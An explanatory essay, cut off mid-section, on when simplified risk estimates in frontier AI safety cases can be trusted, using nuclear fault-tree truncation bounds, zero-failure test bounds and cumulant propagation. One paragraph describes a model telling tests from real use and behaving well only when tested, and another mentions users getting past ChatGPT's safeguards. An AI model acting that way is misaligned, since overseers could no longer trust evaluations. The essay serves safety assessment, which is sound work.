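# When can the risk estimate of a simplified model be trusted? Error bounds and unknown omissions in AI safety cases

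## What is a simplified risk model, and what does it leave out?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted it. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are now using it to decide whether to train or release a system.

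The argument consists of claims, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. This evidence can be test results, expert judgements or reports from people hired to attack the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: that the system would give no real help to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a case needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and that the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. It also reports that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on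 whether safety cases work.

Safety cases are still new in AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), guidance on how to bring the results of risk analysis into a safety case is still underdeveloped.

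### Risk models and risk thresholds

A claim that risk is not "unacceptable" requires a standard, such as a risk threshold, which is the highest risk at which the decision-maker would still go ahead. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a threshold usually specifies both. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

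Comparing a system with such a threshold requires an estimate of the system's risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe each scenario is. They want risk models to inform safety cases, and warn against treating a safety case as a replacement for a risk model.

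Many AI developers set thresholds for what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, without estimating the resulting harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that they do this because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. It also notes that a capability test used as a stand-in for risk leaves out how many malicious people would use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well prepared society is, all of which affect the risk.

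A worked example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes directly from a risk estimate to a deployment decision. An organisation has a threshold of 0.25, and testing and field data give its system a risk score of 0.18, so the system is considered acceptable for deployment. If the score behaves like a probability, this conclusion follows only if the causes of harm missing from the score would add no more than 0.07.

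### An invented example

The example below is invented, and its round numbers describe no real product. Later sections return to it.

Each year, people make 10,000 attempts to get an AI service to help with something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks. The service has three safeguards: the model is trained to refuse, a filter scans its answers, and a monitor looks for suspicious accounts and blocks them. Each safeguard, tested by itself, lets through 1 attempt in 100. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three.

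Suppose the safeguards fail independently, so that an attempt which has passed one of them is no likelier than any other attempt to pass the next. Then the probabilities multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 successes per attempt

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 successes a year

That is about one success a century. The company's risk threshold is 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. With 10,000 attempts a year, that is 1 in 100,000 per attempt. (A small yearly rate is nearly the same as the probability of at least one success in the year. For example, a rate of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.095.) The estimate is a tenth of the threshold, or 0.09 successes a year below it.

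The layered design has real counterparts. OpenAI's account of November 2026 describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. The invented company goes further and uses multiplication to turn a general preference for layers into a number.

### Why models simplify, and what that does to the estimate

Nuclear engineers have had to write rules for this problem. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), better known as NUREG-1855, sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) traces the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a reactor's core and estimates how often they would occur.

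They explain that a model with every event that could start an accident, and every way each component could fail, would be too unwieldy to use. So analysts group similar starting events and give each group characteristics at least as bad as those of any member. Analysts also assume that a backup system fails at the moment the plant needs it, although it might run for a while first. They leave other things out because no method exists for analysing them, or because money and time run short.

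AI developers face the same limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that risk models containing all possible scenarios are extremely difficult to develop, and relays advice to start with a limited number. AI developers also lack the kind of blueprint that a reactor's designers can work from. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no such account of a model's internal logic, because training produces it by fitting billions of numbers to data. An analyst therefore cannot derive a list of possible failures from the design.

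Whatever the reason for the gaps, their effect on the estimate can be written in one line:

true risk = model estimate + omitted terms

An omitted term is the part of the difference between the true risk and the model's estimate that comes from something the model leaves out. If the numbers put into the model are right, the true risk equals the estimate plus the omitted terms by definition, so this equation is useful only once someone can say how large those terms are. Omitted terms can be negative. For example, reactor analysts sometimes leave out of their model a cooling-water system that might help in an accident, which makes their risk estimate too high. An omitted term can also come from an interaction between two parts the model does include, rather than from a separate cause of harm.

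How much trouble an omission causes depends largely on what the analyst knows about it. Sometimes the analyst can name what is missing and prove a limit on the risk it adds. For example, a starting event that happens less than once in 100 million years cannot lead to core damage more often than that, however badly the plant responds, and Drouin and colleagues accept this frequency as a reason to leave such an event out. This bound is only as reliable as the frequency estimate behind it. The analyst then checks whether the model's risk estimate plus the bound stays under the threshold.

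Analysts can often name something a model omits but cannot bound how much it changes the risk estimate. For example, ageing equipment and the way an organisation runs its plant both affect accident risk, but analysts have not agreed on how to model either, and reactor models typically leave out both.

Some omissions have not been noticed by anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a likely case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed novel failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Any risk estimate based on the earlier evaluations would have left out those failures, and nothing in the results would have shown the gap. Once staff had seen the failures, they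 could name and test for them, which is much better than not knowing about them but does not bound the error from leaving them out.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The probabilities in a risk model describe chance events, such as whether a pump will start when an operator presses the button or whether a given attempt will get past a filter. Drouin and colleagues call this aleatory uncertainty, and learning more about the system does not reduce it. They use epistemic uncertainty to mean doubt about whether the model represents the system properly, and divide it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

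Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the model's inputs. Serious failures are rare, so a failure rate is often estimated from a handful of events and may be far off. Analysts express this doubt as a probability distribution over possible values and carry it through the calculation. In the invented example, the company has run a finite number of tests on each safeguard, so the real failure rate might not be 1 in 100.

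Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model's structure and assumptions are right. Under the NUREG-1855 definition, it arises when analysts could represent part of the system in several ways and none is clearly more correct. Two examples are how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after a loss of cooling and how to calculate the chance that a single cause disables several components. Analysts usually choose one approach and check how much the results change under the alternatives. The company's decision to multiply three failure rates is a choice of this kind.

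Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues divide it into known and unknown. For example, the people involved may know that a plant has no earthquake model, or that its model covers normal operation but not shutdown. For a known gap, they recommend either extending the model or using a separate analysis to show that the missing part is too small to matter. That analysis tries to put a bound on an omission that had none.

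No analysis, probabilistic or otherwise, can address a failure mode that nobody knows about. For these unknown gaps, the Commission instead relies on layers of defence, safety margins, and monitoring how the plant performs after the decision.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that no precise line separates parameter from model uncertainty, because changing a number can amount to slightly changing the model. One could also describe multiplying the three rates as either a doubtful model structure or the omission of some cause that defeats several safeguards. The labels matter mainly because analysts have fairly mature methods for parameter uncertainty but typically handle the other two less formally. A narrow range around a risk estimate may therefore reflect only uncertainty about the inputs.

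### Best estimates and conservative estimates

A best estimate is meant to be close to the true value and may be too high or too low. A conservative estimate is meant to err only by overstating the risk. NUREG-1855 also has a stricter category, the bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on its probability. For the chance that an operator makes a mistake, a best estimate uses a realistic probability, a conservative estimate uses a higher one, and a bounding estimate uses 1. A bounding analysis of fires might assume that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that the suppression system does nothing.

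Many reactor guidelines call for a comparison with the mean of the uncertainty distribution, which is closer to a best estimate. Conservative and bounding figures are useful for showing that something is too small to matter, because a realistic figure is unnecessary if even the pessimistic one is tiny.

A pessimistic input does not make the whole estimate conservative if another input is too optimistic, and Drouin and colleagues ask that any parts that are not conservative at least be realistic. Heavy pessimism about one input can also hide the most important contributors to the risk. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts generally assume simplification makes an estimate somewhat conservative. That assumption seems reasonable when the analyst has replaced a range of events with the worst one, but much less so when the analyst has left out a cause of harm, because that lowers the estimate.

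Even a bounding analysis covers only known possible outcomes that are "credible", meaning that relevant experts could believe in them. If the invented company replaced its 1 in 100 with a more pessimistic figure for every safeguard, its estimate would still leave out attacks that never encounter the safeguards.

### What the invented example leaves out

Some of the omissions are easy to name:

- The three safeguards may share a weakness. A request broken into harmless-looking pieces might get past the model's training, the filter and the monitor alike, and the multiplication assumes that this happens no more often than chance would have it.
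- Attackers learn. The model treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same odds, but a person whose request fails can rephrase it, and can tell others what worked.
- Some routes avoid the safeguards. A thief with a copy of the model could run it without the filter or the monitor, and an employee might have access with both switched off.
- Safeguards change. The failure rates describe the versions that the company tested, on a day when all three were running, and an update or an outage could alter any of them.
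- The model might cause harm with no attacker involved, for instance by taking a damaging step during a long task that its user meant innocently.
- Successes differ in severity. The estimate counts each as one, whether it leads to a stolen password or a hospital without power.
- Some people who get past all three safeguards will lack the skill or the nerve to use what they obtain. If the company cares about harm in the world, this omission makes its estimate too high.

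The count of 10,000 attempts can include only those that somebody recognised as harmful. It is a borderline case because one could treat the harmful attempts that nobody recognised as either an error in an input or a missing part of the model.

None of these items has a bound yet. Outages may be the easiest to bound, because they should appear in the company's logs. Bounding a shared weakness would require at least testing the three safeguards together, and the company has tested them only one at a time.

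## When does a known error bound make an approximate estimate usable?

An error bound is a justified limit on how far an estimate can be from the true risk, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. The closer an estimate is to the risk threshold, the smaller the bound must be, and an estimate just below the threshold is usable only if the bound is close to zero.

Call the model's estimate M, the bound B and the threshold T. If the true risk lies within B of M, the comparison can come out in three ways:

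- M + B ≤ T: even the highest possible risk is acceptable, so the estimate supports the safety claim.
- M − B > T: even the lowest possible risk is too high, so the estimate refutes the claim.
- Anything in between: the true risk could be on either side of the threshold, so the estimate decides nothing.

In the invented example, M is 0.01 successes a year and T is 0.1. Suppose the filter and the monitor share a server and sometimes go down together, leaving only the AI's trained refusals, which let through 1 attempt in 100. If no more than 2 of the year's 10,000 attempts arrive during these outages, the outages add at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successes a year. The total is then at most 0.03, which is below T, so the claim holds even though the simplified model leaves outages out.

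If up to 20 attempts could arrive during outages, the bound would be 0.2. Outages can only add to the estimate, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.21. The service might still be safe enough, but the company could no longer support its safety claim. It would have to find a tighter bound, shorten the outages, or add the outage route to the model and estimate its risk properly.

The bound of 0.02 also assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year. At that pace, 10,000 attempts a year is slightly more than one an hour, so 2 attempts correspond to about an hour and three quarters of outages. An attacker who noticed an outage could send hundreds of attempts in that time, and the bound would fail. The company could stop relying on the trained refusals and count every attempt during an outage as a success, but the bound would then be 2 successes a year, twenty times the threshold.

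When a model has several omissions, their error bounds add up. The example allows a total error of 0.09, which is enough for four omissions bounded at 0.02 each (0.08 in total) but not five (0.10). If even one omission has no bound, the total error has no bound either, however small the other errors are. The rule also assumes that the inputs to M are correct, so any uncertainty about the failure rate of 1 in 100 needs its own allowance.

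### Types of error bound

An absolute bound has the same units as the risk, so the analyst can use it in the rule directly, but a relative bound is a fraction of the estimate and has to be multiplied by it first. The invented estimate is a tenth of the threshold, so it could be too low by 900% without the true risk exceeding the threshold. An estimate of 0.098 could not be too low by even 5%, because 0.098 × 1.05 is about 0.103, which is above the threshold. If the bound is instead a fraction of the true value, an estimate that may be too low by 50% means the true value may be twice the estimate.

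The rule above uses a two-sided bound, which limits the error in both directions, but many bounds are one-sided. *Approximate Fault-Tree Analysis with Prescribed Accuracy* (Schneeweiss, 1987) describes a method in which the analyst chooses a maximum error and gets a failure probability that is too high by at most that amount. If an estimate can only be too high, M ≤ T is enough to support a safety claim, and the analyst needs B only to refute one. If an estimate can only be too low, M > T is enough to refute the claim, but the analyst needs B to support it.

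A worst-case bound holds for every system that meets its conditions, so it can support a claim about one particular system, which an average-case bound cannot do by itself. If a method's error averages 0.02 successes a year over 100 systems, one system could have an error of 2 if the other 99 had none. If errors are never negative, at most 22% of the systems can have an error of 0.09 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.02. That limit might satisfy a regulator who oversees all 100 systems. A company with one system would also need a reason to treat it as a random draw from the group.

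Some bounds hold only with a stated level of confidence, usually because they come from a random sample. They can support a claim at that level of confidence, and the safety case should include the remaining doubt.

An asymptotic bound describes how the error changes as a calculation becomes finer or a sample larger. It might show that the error shrinks towards zero, or that it is at most some unknown constant divided by the number of samples. This is a good reason to keep computing, but it doesn't give a numerical limit on the error when the analyst stops. To use the bound in the rule, the analyst also needs to know the constant.

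### Cut sets and the rare-event approximation

Engineers routinely use error bounds in fault tree analysis. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to the basic events that could cause it, such as a stuck valve. Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any of them does. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. The nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

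A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but not if any one of them is removed. In the invented example, one minimal cut set is the failure of all three safeguards. Another is an outage of the filter and monitor together with a failure of the trained refusals.

Jahanian works through an industrial safety system that fails if both of its ways of detecting a hazard fail, or if both of its valves do. The system has seven basic events and seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of those events. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the two events in a cut set to get its probability, which assumes that the events are independent. Both valves fail with a probability of about 4.29 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole system fails with a probability of about 4.50 × 10⁻⁵, so the valves account for roughly 95% of the risk.

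The top event occurs if at least one cut set occurs. Let P be its probability, and let S1 be the sum of the probabilities of all the cut sets. S1 can be too high because it double-counts occasions when two cut sets occur together. An exact calculation subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, adds back the probability of each group of three occurring together, and so on. Jahanian calls this hard to implement for large trees. The rare-event approximation omits these corrections and uses S1 as the estimate of P.

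Let S2 be the sum over all pairs of the probability that both cut sets in the pair occur. The first two Bonferroni inequalities are then:

S1 − S2 ≤ P ≤ S1

To see why the bounds hold, consider an occasion on which exactly n cut sets occur. If n is zero, the occasion adds nothing to P, S1 or S2. Otherwise it counts once towards P, n times towards S1 and n(n − 1)/2 times towards S2. Its contribution to S1 − S2 is therefore 1 when n is 1 or 2, 0 when n is 3, and negative when n is larger. Since this is never more than its contribution to P, and its contribution to S1 is never less, S1 − S2 is a lower bound on P and S1 is an upper bound.

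Suppose there are ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.001. S1 is then 0.01. Each of the 45 pairs has a probability of 0.000001, so S2 is 0.000045. The true probability lies between 0.009955 and 0.01, and the rare-event approximation is too high by less than half a percent. The safety claim holds if the threshold is 0.01 and fails if it is 0.0099. A threshold of 0.00998 lies between the two bounds, so they don't settle the claim. The analyst can then add the sum over groups of three, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.009955 and shows that the claim holds.

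The inequalities still hold when cut sets overlap heavily, but they may be useless. Suppose all ten cut sets contain the same rare event, with probability 0.001, and everything else in them is almost certain to occur. S1 is still about 0.01, although the true probability is about 0.001. S2 is now about 0.045, so the lower limit is negative. (Jahanian derives the upper limit by arguing that each sum in the series is no larger than the one before it. That is false here, because S2 is larger than S1, but the upper limit is still correct.) S1 is also uninformative when failures are common. With ten independent cut sets, each with probability 0.2, S1 is 2, while the true probability is about 0.89.

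Jahanian gives a tighter upper limit, proved by Esary and Proschan. It is the probability that at least one cut set would occur if the cut sets were independent, which equals 1 minus the product of (1 − cut set probability) over all the cut sets. In the overlapping example, it barely improves on S1 until the analyst factors out the event that all ten cut sets share, which brings the limit down to about 0.001. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, finds that S1 is accurate if all the basic events have low probabilities, and that the tighter limit then adds negligible accuracy. In Jahanian's industrial example, S1 and the tighter limit differ by about two parts in a million.

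The tighter limit also needs more conditions. It can fail in a tree where a component can contribute to the top event by working as well as by failing. In the extreme case, one cut set is "the valve is open" and another is "the valve is shut", each with a probability of 0.5. One of the two must occur, so the true probability is 1. The formula gives 0.75, while S1 correctly gives 1. A program that applies the formula literally would also lose any cut set with a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ or less, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 minus 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1.

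### Why a cut-off does not bound the error

Large fault trees can have more cut sets than a computer can list. Analysts therefore choose a cut-off probability, such as 10⁻¹², and discard every cut set below it. This truncation makes the calculation feasible, but it lowers the risk estimate, which is the dangerous direction for an error, because each discarded cut set is a way for the system to fail.

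The cut-off limits the probability of each discarded cut set, but not their sum. A million discarded cut sets, each just below 10⁻¹², may add up to almost 10⁻⁶. That would be too small to matter for a threshold of 10⁻⁴, but almost ten times a threshold of 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the cut-off by the number of discarded cut sets gives a valid bound, but analysts may not know that number because they cannot recover the cut sets their software eliminates while it is solving the tree (Jung, Yang and Ha, 2004, *Development of Measures for the Truncation Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*).

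Some analysts instead discard long cut sets, reasoning that many things rarely go wrong at once. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992), in *Évaluation probabiliste approchée des grands arbres de défaillance*, point out that this can also fail, because a long cut set of likely events may be more probable than a short one of unlikely events. They add that either method gives a lower bound on the probability, and that the analyst does not know even the order of magnitude of the error.

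If the analyst has an upper bound on the discarded sum, the risk is at most that bound plus S1 for the cut sets that were kept. The analyst can then compare this total with the threshold.

### Bounding and estimating truncation error

Modarres and Dezfuli (1984), in *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*, showed how to calculate the maximum error using the number of basic events and the highest probability among them. According to Kervegant and colleagues, the method assumes that every combination of events of a given size could be a cut set, and that every event is as likely as the most likely one.

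These assumptions make the bound safe, but they can also make it very loose. In one example from Kervegant and colleagues, a tree has 1,000 basic events, each with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It has two cut sets of one event and two cut sets of two events, and the number of larger ones is unknown. The probabilities of the known cut sets add up to an estimate of about 0.0004. There are about 166 million possible groups of three events, each with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², which gives 0.0013 for that size alone. Adding the larger sizes brings the bound to about 0.0014, more than three times the estimate. The bound is this high because the method counts every possible combination of three or more events, including those that may not be cut sets. If it treated pairs the same way, it would count all 499,500 possible pairs, although only two of them are cut sets.

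Kervegant and colleagues tightened a related method, published by R. P. Hughes in 1986, that uses the actual probability of each event. They added limits, which fault tree software can often supply, on the number and length of cut sets. They tried both versions on two trees small enough to solve exactly.

For the first tree, Hughes's method gave a maximum error of 590%, although the real error was close to zero. The additional information reduced the maximum to 0.69%. But even the 590% bound would have been good enough for any realistic threshold, because the probability was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and an error of that size would raise it only to 9.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

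In the second tree, the improvement could have changed a decision. The exact probability was 0.00092. Hughes's method put it between 0.00087 and 0.0214, and the improved method, which also split the tree into simpler parts, put it between 0.0009 and 0.0024. With a threshold of 0.01, the same system would have had an inconclusive result under Hughes's method and a result that supported the safety claim under the improved one.

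Another way to keep a bound during the calculation is to generate the cut sets in order of size. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes an automated method that does this and keeps both a lower and an upper bound on the full collection of cut sets as it runs.

Nuclear analysts have often relied on a stopping rule instead. Choi (2010), in *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs*, reports the rule from the 2009 edition of the American standard for reactor risk assessments. The analyst repeatedly lowers the cut-off by a factor of ten, and the result counts as sufficiently converged when the changes in it are getting smaller and the last one is below 5%.

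The remaining error can be larger than the last change, because the rule requires the changes to shrink but does not specify how fast. After a last change of 5%, the remaining steps add up to another 5% if each adds half as much as the one before, but to 45% if each adds 90% as much.

Choi fitted a curve to the changes and extended it to estimate what was still missing. At Shin-Wolsong, a Korean plant, each step added about half as much as the previous one. He considers it very likely that his measure is always an upper bound, based on its use in many Korean assessments. Its good record doesn't prove this, since the changes could stop following the curve at cut-offs that nobody has tried. His formula also integrates the fitted curve, and if the integral starts at the next step, as his notation suggests, the result is about a quarter less than the sum of the fitted steps.

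He applied the method to 11 reactor assessments and found that a cut-off that is adequate for one plant can be poor for another. At a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹, the missing risk was about 1% of the calculated figure for one plant and 13% for another. The original reports had also counted overlaps between cut sets more than once, which raised their figures by 0.4% to 2.6%. In seven of the 11, the overcounting exceeded the truncation error, so the reported risk was slightly too high. In the two worst cases it was about 9% too low. The two errors happened to offset each other in most of these assessments, but they won't necessarily do so elsewhere.

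Sampling can estimate the truncation error more directly. In *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, Choi and Cho drew random combinations of failed components and counted how often the full tree failed while the truncated version did not. They tested this on a tree with 677 basic events, using 100 million samples for each cut-off. At a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, they kept 230 cut sets and estimated the truncation error at 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

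The paper's results can be used to check the limit. Lowering the cut-off to 10⁻¹², which kept 12,201 cut sets, raised the calculated probability by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the limit. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculated probabilities may count some overlaps twice, in which case part of the rise is not real. At the lowest cut-off, 10⁻¹⁵, none of the samples showed a difference, and the published table gives both the error and its 95% limit as zero. That limit cannot be right, because even if the true error were 3 × 10⁻⁸, a set of 100 million independent samples would show no difference about 5% of the time. A limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ would be more defensible.

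Jung and colleagues built two quick measures of truncation error into fault tree software and tested them on the Ulchin 3 and 4 reactors in Korea. The first adds up only the discarded cut sets that the software can easily recover, so it is a lower bound on the error. An analyst can use it to reject a cut-off as too high, but not to confirm that one is low enough. The second is an approximation that approaches the true error as the cut-off approaches zero, and in the test it behaved like an upper bound. To bring the measured error below 1%, an analyst would need a cut-off below 10⁻¹¹ by the first measure and below 10⁻¹³ by the second.

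An estimate of the error can also improve the result. *Incorporation of Truncation Errors in Auxiliary Feed Water System PSA by CUTREE* (Lee and Cho, 2009) adds the estimated truncation error to a result for a reactor's backup water supply, calculated from a short list of cut sets. The corrected result was very close to the one from a much longer list. The correction also changed how some components ranked by importance, so truncation can mislead engineers about what to fix even when the total is nearly right.

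Cepin (2005), in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, finds that models with more basic events need stricter cut-offs than the guidance of the time recommended. He also warns that a plant change could look acceptable under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria with a loose cut-off and unacceptable with a stricter one. An analyst who compares M with T and leaves out B can wrongly accept such a change.

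### Causes missing from the fault tree

All these methods compare a shortened calculation with the full fault tree. Lowering the cut-off brings the result closer to the full tree's result, which equals the true risk only if the tree contains every cause of harm and has the right probabilities. A reactor model that omits earthquakes can have zero truncation error and still miss every accident that an earthquake would start. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, writes that the final results of these assessments are generally inaccurate and imprecise, mainly because the analysis does not address all the contributors to risk and because of parameter and model uncertainty.

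The invented company could draw a fault tree with its three safeguards and the outages, list every cut set and discard none. The tree's total would be at most 0.03 successes a year, with no truncation error. If the tree left out theft of the model, theft could still add 0.01 or 10 successes a year, and it would need its own bound, as the outages did.

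## Which error bounds can be proved for AI systems?

A fault tree covers only the causes of failure that an analyst put into it, but tests of the whole system can also give evidence about causes that nobody has thought of. If testers attack the invented service 300,000 times without success, the result is evidence against every cause of failure that could have shown up in those attacks.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A record of N trials without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one,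 a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 3% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 2%.

The company's threshold is 1 success in 100,000 attempts, so it needs about 300,000 trials without a success. Each trial has to be an attack on all three safeguards together. The bound then doesn't depend on the safeguards failing independently, as the company's original calculation did.

A service could fail this test even if the company's estimate of 1 in a million is right, because 300,000 trials would still produce at least one success about 26% of the time. One success raises the upper limit to about 4.7/N, so the company would then need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second success. It can't run a new set of 300,000 after each failed test and report only the set with no successes, because a service exactly at the threshold passes a single run 5% of the time but at least one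 run in three 14% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 300,000 attempts by slightly rewording 300 attacks, the attempts may support a bound little tighter than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/N bound applies to attempts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Total variation distance, written d, measures how different real attempts are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The attempt gets past the safeguards" is one such event, so its probability in real use can be at most d higher than in the tests. This assumes that the service responds to a given attempt in the same way in both settings. With 95% confidence:

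failure probability in real use ≤ 3/N + d

After 600,000 clean trials, 3/N is 5 in a million, which leaves 5 in a million for d. If some share of real attempts is of a kind the tests could never have included, d is at least that share. At 10,000 attempts a year, d can stay within this limit only if such attempts occur no more than once every 20 years on average.

The developer is unlikely to be able to show that d is so small. Before release, it has no real attempts to compare with the tests. After a year it has 10,000, and if none of them looks new, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the share of attempts that are of a new kind. That bound is 60 times too high to show that d is small enough.

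People also change their behaviour in response to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car may have driven a million miles safely, but if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, that record no longer gives the failure rate.

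The model may be able to tell a test from real use. Given one input that is equally likely to come from either, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + d)/2. So if the model guesses correctly 75% of the time, d is at least 0.5 and the bound is useless. This matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment.

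A large d doesn't prove that the service is dangerous, because d also counts harmless differences, such as a change in the language people use. Another bound uses the ratio between the two distributions. If no attempt is more than r times as likely in real use as in the tests, the failure probability in real use is at most r times that in the tests. With r = 10, the company would need 3 million trials without a failure. It could keep r finite by testing on a very broad mixture of inputs, but it would then have to show that failures are extremely rare in that mixture, which is hard to do by sampling.

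### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center is trying to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

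The method is meant to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs. It can also estimate a risk, because the probability of an event is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

The method describes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single variable measures how lopsided its distribution is. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) has no cumulants above the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For example, if a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 goes through a ReLU, the result has a mean of about 0.40, a variance of about 0.34 and a third-order cumulant of about 0.33.

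The calculation starts with the inputs, which are Gaussian, and goes through the network one layer at a time:

- At a matrix multiplication, the cumulants change by an exact rule. If the means are μ and the covariances are Σ, multiplying by W turns them into Wμ and WΣWᵀ, and the higher cumulants follow the same pattern.
- At an activation function, the new cumulants are a long sum of products of the old ones. The method keeps only part of this sum.
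- Throughout, the method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops almost everything above it.

The omissions are small because each number entering a neuron is a sum of n terms with random weights. When n is large, such a sum is close to Gaussian, so its higher cumulants are close to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth) is of order 1/n^K. With K = 3, doubling the width n should cut this error to about an eighth.

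Sampling has a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of samples. For a network of width n and fixed depth, it takes on the order of n²/ε² arithmetic operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation takes on the order of n/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². On a wide enough network, it therefore needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor of about n.

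The proof depends on two corrections. The first is a more careful calculation of the terms that involve the same neuron more than once. These terms stay large because a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) does not shrink as the network gets wider, while the covariance between two different neurons does. The second correction applies when K is odd, and adds one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1.

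The case K = 1 shows why this extra number is necessary. In this case, the method tracks the means, and the extra number is the total variance. In the networks that Wu and colleagues tested, each sum entering the first ReLU has a variance of about 2, so the mean after the ReLU is about 0.56. A version that tracks only means and assumes a variance of 1 gets 0.40 at any network width. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections in tests on networks with 4 hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the error stopped shrinking as the width grew.

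With the corrections, the method did well on shallow networks. The tests used ReLU networks up to 256 wide, with about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. On networks with 2 hidden layers, the faster versions had errors around 1,000 times smaller than those of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. On networks with 4 hidden layers, their errors were around 10 to 100 times smaller. On networks with 8, the faster versions began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

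Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to L^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. When K is 4, going from 4 layers to 8 would multiply the limit on the error by 16, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling leaves out the current program's redundant operations and counts all others equally, although a small fraction of them take most of the running time. Measured by running time, the method still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller.

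### Rare events, and the limits of the theorem

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used networks with a width of 256 and set K to 3, which took about as much compute as sampling with N = 5,695.

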